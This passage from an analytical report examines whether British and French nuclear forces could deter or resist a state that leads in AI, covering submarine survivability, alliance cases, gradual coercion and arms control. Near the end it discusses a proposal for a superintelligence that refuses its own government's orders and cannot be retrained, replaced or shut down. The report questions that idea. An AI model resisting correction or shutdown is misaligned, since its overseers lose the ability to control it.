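Macron's additional warheads could therefore help France get past missile defences if it puts them on submarines, but they would not make the submarines harder to find. For that, Britain and France need more boats at sea and better protection for them as they leave port. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Against detection at sea | Against missile defence |
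|---|---|---|
| More warheads on submarine missiles | no help | more targets to stop |
| Better decoys on missiles | no help | harder to tell warheads from decoys |
| More boats at sea | more boats to find | more missiles, fired from more places |
| Coordinated patrols | fewer moments when both boats are exposed | little help unless more boats sail |
| Joint searches outside ports | harder to follow a boat | no help |
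| Dispersed French aircraft | a second force to destroy | missiles that fly low, not through space |

Britain would struggle to send out more boats. In 2026 one of its missile submarines returned from about 205 days at sea, UK Defence Journal reported, and another's overhaul had taken four years longer than planned. The government launched a plan in January to speed up maintenance, but the extra docking space it wants at Faslane is not due until the early 2030s. France can send out extra boats more easily, as it did in 2022. But either country would need warning, because a surprise attack could hit the extra boats while they were still in port.

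Without enlarging their fleets, the two navies could coordinate under the Northwood Declaration, timing departures so that one country's boat was already in deep water whenever the other's was leaving port. France sends out about five patrols a year if each lasts 70 days, while Britain needs only about two at recent patrol lengths. The long British patrols at least give an enemy fewer chances to start following a boat.

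Dispersed French aircraft would protect against a breakthrough in submarine detection, because finding submarines does not help an attacker destroy aircraft on allied airfields. If a detection method had a 90 per cent chance of finding every submarine, and there were an independent 20 per cent chance that some aircraft would survive and get through, the aircraft would raise the chance that France or Britain could retaliate from 10 to 28 per cent. Adding two submarines instead would leave it at 10 per cent, because a method that found the others would find them too.

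But the aircraft would have to leave their three main bases before the attack, and satellites could watch the airfields they moved to. The aircraft are also much more useful against Russia than against an AI leader. The Rafale has a range of about 2,000 kilometres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2025), and its nuclear missile adds perhaps 600. With tankers it could reach Russia from Poland or Sweden. Reaching China or the United States would take several refuellings, so against either country France would still depend almost entirely on its submarines.

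## European and American guarantees compared if one state leads in AI

At the end of 2026, American companies have the most capable AI systems, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Russia is far behind both, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says it has almost no ability to compete. Russia, the country Europe most wants to deter, is therefore very unlikely to become an AI leader. The United States is not yet far enough ahead to disarm a nuclear rival, which Pimpale thinks would require a lead of at least two years.

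The effect of such a lead on Europe would depend on which country had it and how that country treated Europe and Russia. There seems to be no published comparison of European and American nuclear protection in that case, so the answers in the table are inferences from work on narrower questions.

| Case | What French and British forces could do | Would an American guarantee do better? |
|---|---|---|
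| The United States leads and stays committed | make Russia's calculations harder | yes, by a wide margin |
| The United States leads and withdraws | deter a Russian nuclear attack on their own countries, but not reliably a small land grab | yes, but Europe would no longer have one |
| The United States leads and puts pressure on Europe | help to deter an attack on France and perhaps Britain | no, because the guarantor is the threat |
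| China leads and equips Russia | much less than today | probably, but by less than today |

### If the United States leads and stays committed

An American lead in AI could ease the oldest problem with the American guarantee, that a president would have to risk New York to defend Hamburg. If AI helped the United States destroy or intercept most Russian missiles, defending Hamburg would be less dangerous for Americans, and Russian leaders would have more reason to expect the United States to do so. But missile defences that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 Russian warheads would still let through ten on average, and a president might not accept that risk to defend Estonia.

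The shield might also protect Americans much better than Europeans. Some of the shorter-range Russian weapons that threaten Europe are cruise missiles and aircraft. Interceptors built to hit ballistic missiles in space could not stop them.

Russian leaders might also act out of fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. AI makes unjustified worries more likely because it is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

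French and British weapons would matter least in this case. They would still force Russia to guess what three governments would do, and they would be some insurance against a future American president who cared less about Europe.

### If the United States leads and withdraws

If the Americans left, Britain and France would face much the same Russia as today. Without Chinese or other outside help, Russia probably could not use AI to find British and French submarines in the Atlantic or to stop most of their missiles. The two countries could still deter a nuclear attack on their own territory, but they would be no better able than before to respond if Russia seized an Estonian town.

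The American lead would matter mainly through what the United States was still willing to sell. With the best American AI, European armies might become strong enough to defend that town without nuclear weapons. Without it, they would have to rely on weaker systems, though Russia probably would too.

Britain would also need the United States to keep supporting its nuclear force. In February 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the House of Commons that the force was "completely operationally independent", according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent*. Britain alone decides whether to fire, but the force depends on two agreements with Washington, both listed in the UK government's August 2026 guide. The 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement covers nuclear materials, technology and information, and the 1963 Polaris Sales Agreement is the basis for the supply of missiles. A US president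 could stop protecting Europe and keep both agreements, but could also threaten to end them in a later dispute with Britain.

Russia itself might become more reckless and make nuclear threats more often. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the American and Chinese economies will grow so fast that Russia's economy and army become obsolete, leaving it with little influence except through nuclear weapons.

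### If the United States leads and puts pressure on Europe

If the United States led in AI, it could make harsher demands of its allies than Trump's claim to Greenland. The American guarantee would not protect Europe from those demands, because it is meant for threats from other countries.

France would be better placed than Britain to deter an American attack. It makes its own missiles and warheads, and an M51 fired from the Atlantic could reach the United States. The French Ministry of Armed Forces says nuclear deterrence protects France's vital interests from any form of aggression by any state. Macron said in March 2026 that no state, however powerful, could escape a French nuclear strike. Britain would have to deter the United States with missiles it cannot maintain without American help, fired from submarines that the US Navy probably knows well.

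Even if French submarines stayed hidden, American leaders would probably not believe that a French president would risk France's destruction over Greenland. They would have even less reason to fear a nuclear response to tariffs or restrictions on AI. French weapons could therefore help deter an attack on France itself, but would do little against the kinds of pressure Washington would be most likely to use.

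### If China leads and equips Russia

The most dangerous case for Britain and France would be if China led in AI and helped Russia. Russia might then be able to follow submarines from Faslane and Île Longue, strengthen the missile defences around Moscow and disrupt European communications.

China might not want to give Russia that much help. Macron described Russia as extremely dependent on China, which gives Beijing influence over Moscow but does not oblige it to share its best technology. A system that could find British submarines or intercept French missiles might also work against Chinese ones, and Russia is a nuclear-armed neighbour. China might prefer to pass on information, such as a submarine's position, and keep the system that produced it. China would also need enough advanced chips. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, described a lasting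 Chinese shortage of computing power, although China would presumably have overcome this if it had taken the lead in AI.

An American guarantee would probably deter Russia better than the French and British forces alone. The United States has a much larger nuclear force and an AI industry that could respond to Chinese advances. But American forces would also be needed in Asia, and a president unsure of deterring China might be reluctant to confront Russia, China's partner, over Estonia.

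The European forces would add more to the American force in this case than in the first, because Russia and China would have to find submarines from three navies.

### Resolve against strength

These cases all depend on how much a weaker nuclear power can resist a stronger one. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend more on "the balance of nerves" than on the balance of power, an idea that comes from theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. The side that cares more about the outcome will run a greater risk of nuclear war, so even a much stronger rival has to be careful about threatening a weaker state's territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence on the matters Russian leaders care about most.

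This argument is stronger for a country defending itself than for one defending an ally. France would care more about its own survival than any attacker would, but it might care less about an Estonian town than Russia would. Estonians would care most, but they have no nuclear weapons. AI would not change these priorities.

AI could change whether retaliation would succeed. Let r be the chance that the threatened government orders retaliation, s the chance that at least one warhead arrives, and C the damage it would do. The attacker's expected loss is r × s × C. The table sets C at 100 and compares a secure French force with one that has only a 9 per cent chance of landing a warhead. The values of r are illustrative guesses.

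| What the AI leader wants | Chance that France orders retaliation | Expected loss if s is 100% | Expected loss if s is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| To conquer France | 50% | 50 | 4.5 |
| To impose harsh trade terms | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.009 |

If the AI leader valued conquering France at 10, retaliation would deter it with the losses in the first column but not with those in the second. If it valued the trade terms at 1, it would impose them in both cases. An AI lead would therefore weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give against conquest, but they give almost no protection against economic demands even without an AI lead.

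The calculation probably understates how cautious leaders would be. An expected loss of 4.5 means a 4.5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the leader's own country, and few presidents would accept that to gain territory. A resolute country can therefore still deter an attack after its weapons have become unreliable, as long as some of them might get through.

### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

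A state that led in AI would not need to risk conquest if it could get what it wanted gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that uses its economic and military lead to demand one concession at a time. Such a state could also slow a rival's industry with cyberattacks that are hard to trace. The essay compares this with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which was partly caused by an expensive arms race with a richer rival that never defeated it in war.

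Suppose a state that led in AI took 20 measures against a European country, such as cutting off a cloud service or demanding a share in a company, and each reduced the country's income by 2 per cent. Together they would reduce it by about a third. No president would threaten nuclear war over the first measure, and the twentieth would give little more reason to do so.

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that any nuclear red lines set by middle powers, countries that are neither superpowers nor weak, would be "both hazy and terminal". Rivals would not know exactly where the lines were, and the threatened punishment would be too extreme to apply in stages. French doctrine has both features by design, since it leaves vital interests undefined and provides for a single warning strike.

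The vagueness would also make gradual pressure risky for the AI leader. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a government might endure great hardship without escalating, or react violently to a small provocation that threatened its honour or hold on power. An AI leader would probably avoid anything that looked like an attack, but it could still choose from many economic measures.

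The French government already plans for some of this. Nicolas Roche, who coordinates its national security planning, told members of parliament in November 2025 that France was preparing for a war in Europe combined with large-scale cyberattacks, sabotage, disinformation and disruption of vital supplies at home (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2025). His answer was national resilience, the ability to absorb such attacks and return quickly to normal. The Ministry of Armed Forces says that strong conventional forces prevent an enemy from bypassing nuclear deterrence "from below". Neither resilience nor conventional forces would fully solve the problem if an American or Chinese company stopped selling its best AI to France.

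### What British and French officials have said

British and French officials do not seem to have publicly discussed whether their nuclear forces could deter a state that leads in AI, though they have said a little about AI in their own forces. On 2 March 2026, the day of Macron's speech at Île Longue, the British minister Pollard answered a question about safeguards for AI in the submarine force. In his answer, *Nuclear Weapons* (Pollard, 2026), he promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however Britain used AI, and refused to give details. He also said that research on the risks of AI in sensitive defence work was under way.

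This promise seems to rule out one possible response to another state's lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch, to ensure retaliation. The Soviet "dead hand" system automated part of that decision. Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose but leave the final act to a submarine's commander.

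The UK government's August 2026 guide says that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent aggression, as well as extreme coercion that Britain cannot counter by other means. It does not mention AI. Macron said in a speech that French weapons should protect the country from all blackmail, and he did not mention AI either. His foreword to France's 2025 strategic review, published by Vie publique, had listed AI among new military technologies and warned that allies could no longer be sure of each other's solidarity.

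Specialists outside government have also written little. An earlier Ifri study of French thinking on AI and nuclear forces drew on "quite a limited pool of documents" and concentrated on command systems. It recommended that France build up expertise among officials, researchers and companies. Governments may have done more in secret, or they may not realise how quickly AI is advancing, which is Leicht's explanation in *The Awareness Gap* for the behaviour of middle powers in general.

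### Keeping nuclear weapons as bargaining power

Tom Davidson, a researcher on advanced AI, proposed a plan for middle powers in a 2026 article for Forethought. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence first and wants countries such as Britain to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while that happens. They would then use that leverage to insist that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them.

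Davidson includes the ability to launch a nuclear second strike in this leverage. He does not want anyone to use it, but thinks it would strengthen the demand. In his optimistic version, the United States agrees because it does not much want to dominate its allies and prefers their cooperation to their nuclear threats.

Britain and France already have the weapons, so this part of the plan would add little to their planned spending. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that nuclear weapons buy time, but argues that the time is useless to a country that cannot develop or deploy advanced AI. An American president would also find it hard to believe a French threat to start a nuclear war over the design of an AI system.

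Nuclear weapons seem more useful in such a negotiation if the French president doesn't explicitly threaten to use them. Their existence would still make an American government less confident of imposing its will by force. Davidson advises middle powers to press their demands early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. This is especially true of nuclear leverage if AI makes submarines easier to find.

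### Securing access to the best AI

Davidson considers access to leading AI the most important source of leverage. He wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. They could invest in AI companies, use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy.

Access would help Europe in three of the four cases. It could improve air defence, the search for vessels following a submarine, and the conventional forces that make nuclear threats less necessary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) also urges middle powers to adopt imported AI instead of waiting for a home-grown equivalent that may never arrive.

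But Europe could lose access when it most needed protection from the United States. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could face restricted services, data theft and worse trade terms. Avoiding those systems, however, could leave them further behind economically and militarily. AI Scenarios calls reliance on a superpower the "Vassal's Wager", because the smaller country would have no recourse if its patron won the AI race and then ignored its sovereignty.

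Davidson has two answers, and both are dangerous. He suggests that middle powers should be willing to turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refuses them access. That threat might work, but carrying it out would help bring about Europe's worst case, in which China leads and supports Russia. He also proposes "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. American leaders would probably regard using them as an act of war, and an enemy might manage to trigger them.

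Under Leicht's more modest approach, countries that want sensitive AI would have to make themselves hard to replace and show that they could keep it secure, much as NATO's nuclear allies do with the military technology they receive. Britain and France have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, which should help them make that case.

### Building data centres and industry

European governments could host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the AI that runs in them. Davidson thinks this would suit AI companies too, because operating abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with the American government. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to get access to advanced American models. This made it dependent on American technology but also a valued partner.

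A data centre in France would be harder for Washington to switch off than one in Virginia. But it would probably still need American chips and new versions of American software, so France might gain months or a few years of protection rather than independence. Factories would be a more lasting advantage, because even a country with superintelligence needs machines, batteries and semiconductors. Europe could use the same factories to make drones and interceptors for its own defence.

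AI Scenarios names the Netherlands among the countries that could delay an American or Chinese AI programme by withholding supplies, but predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years. The Dutch advantage may therefore be greatest before any state has a decisive lead.

Europe would be more independent if it developed leading AI itself. Oxford Martin School argues that mid-sized economies could challenge the leaders by pooling their talent and computing power. Davidson thinks it would be very hard for middle powers to catch up and does not recommend trying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether national control of AI is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers. A shared European system a year behind the Americans could still be valuable against Russia, which has nothing comparable.

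### Limits on AI-enabled weapons

Davidson's proposal for superintelligence that refuses to attack middle powers is a form of arms control. He recognises that it would be hard to make binding, because the United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, replace it or shut down its data centres by force. Inspectors would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and the American government, which is much harder than checking how engineers trained a model. Americans might also reasonably refuse to give an AI system that much power.

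Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety over a race for superintelligence. They note that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the winner of a race may not dominate its rivals completely. A slower contest would help Britain and France in every case by giving them more time to adapt, but whether it happens would depend mostly on Washington and Beijing.

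Limits on hardware might be more practical than limits on AI models, because other countries can count interceptors in orbit but cannot easily tell what software can do. A treaty capping those interceptors would help small nuclear forces remain effective. It would not stop anyone from looking for submarines, and inspectors would find seabed sensors much harder to count.

Macron has called for new arms control rules that Europeans help to write, covering conventional and eventually nuclear forces. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned its treaty limits on missile defence. The United States is now building the Golden Dome missile shield, so it has little reason to accept new limits. Europeans would still have a better chance of negotiating limits while the shield is unfinished than after an AI leader has a working one.
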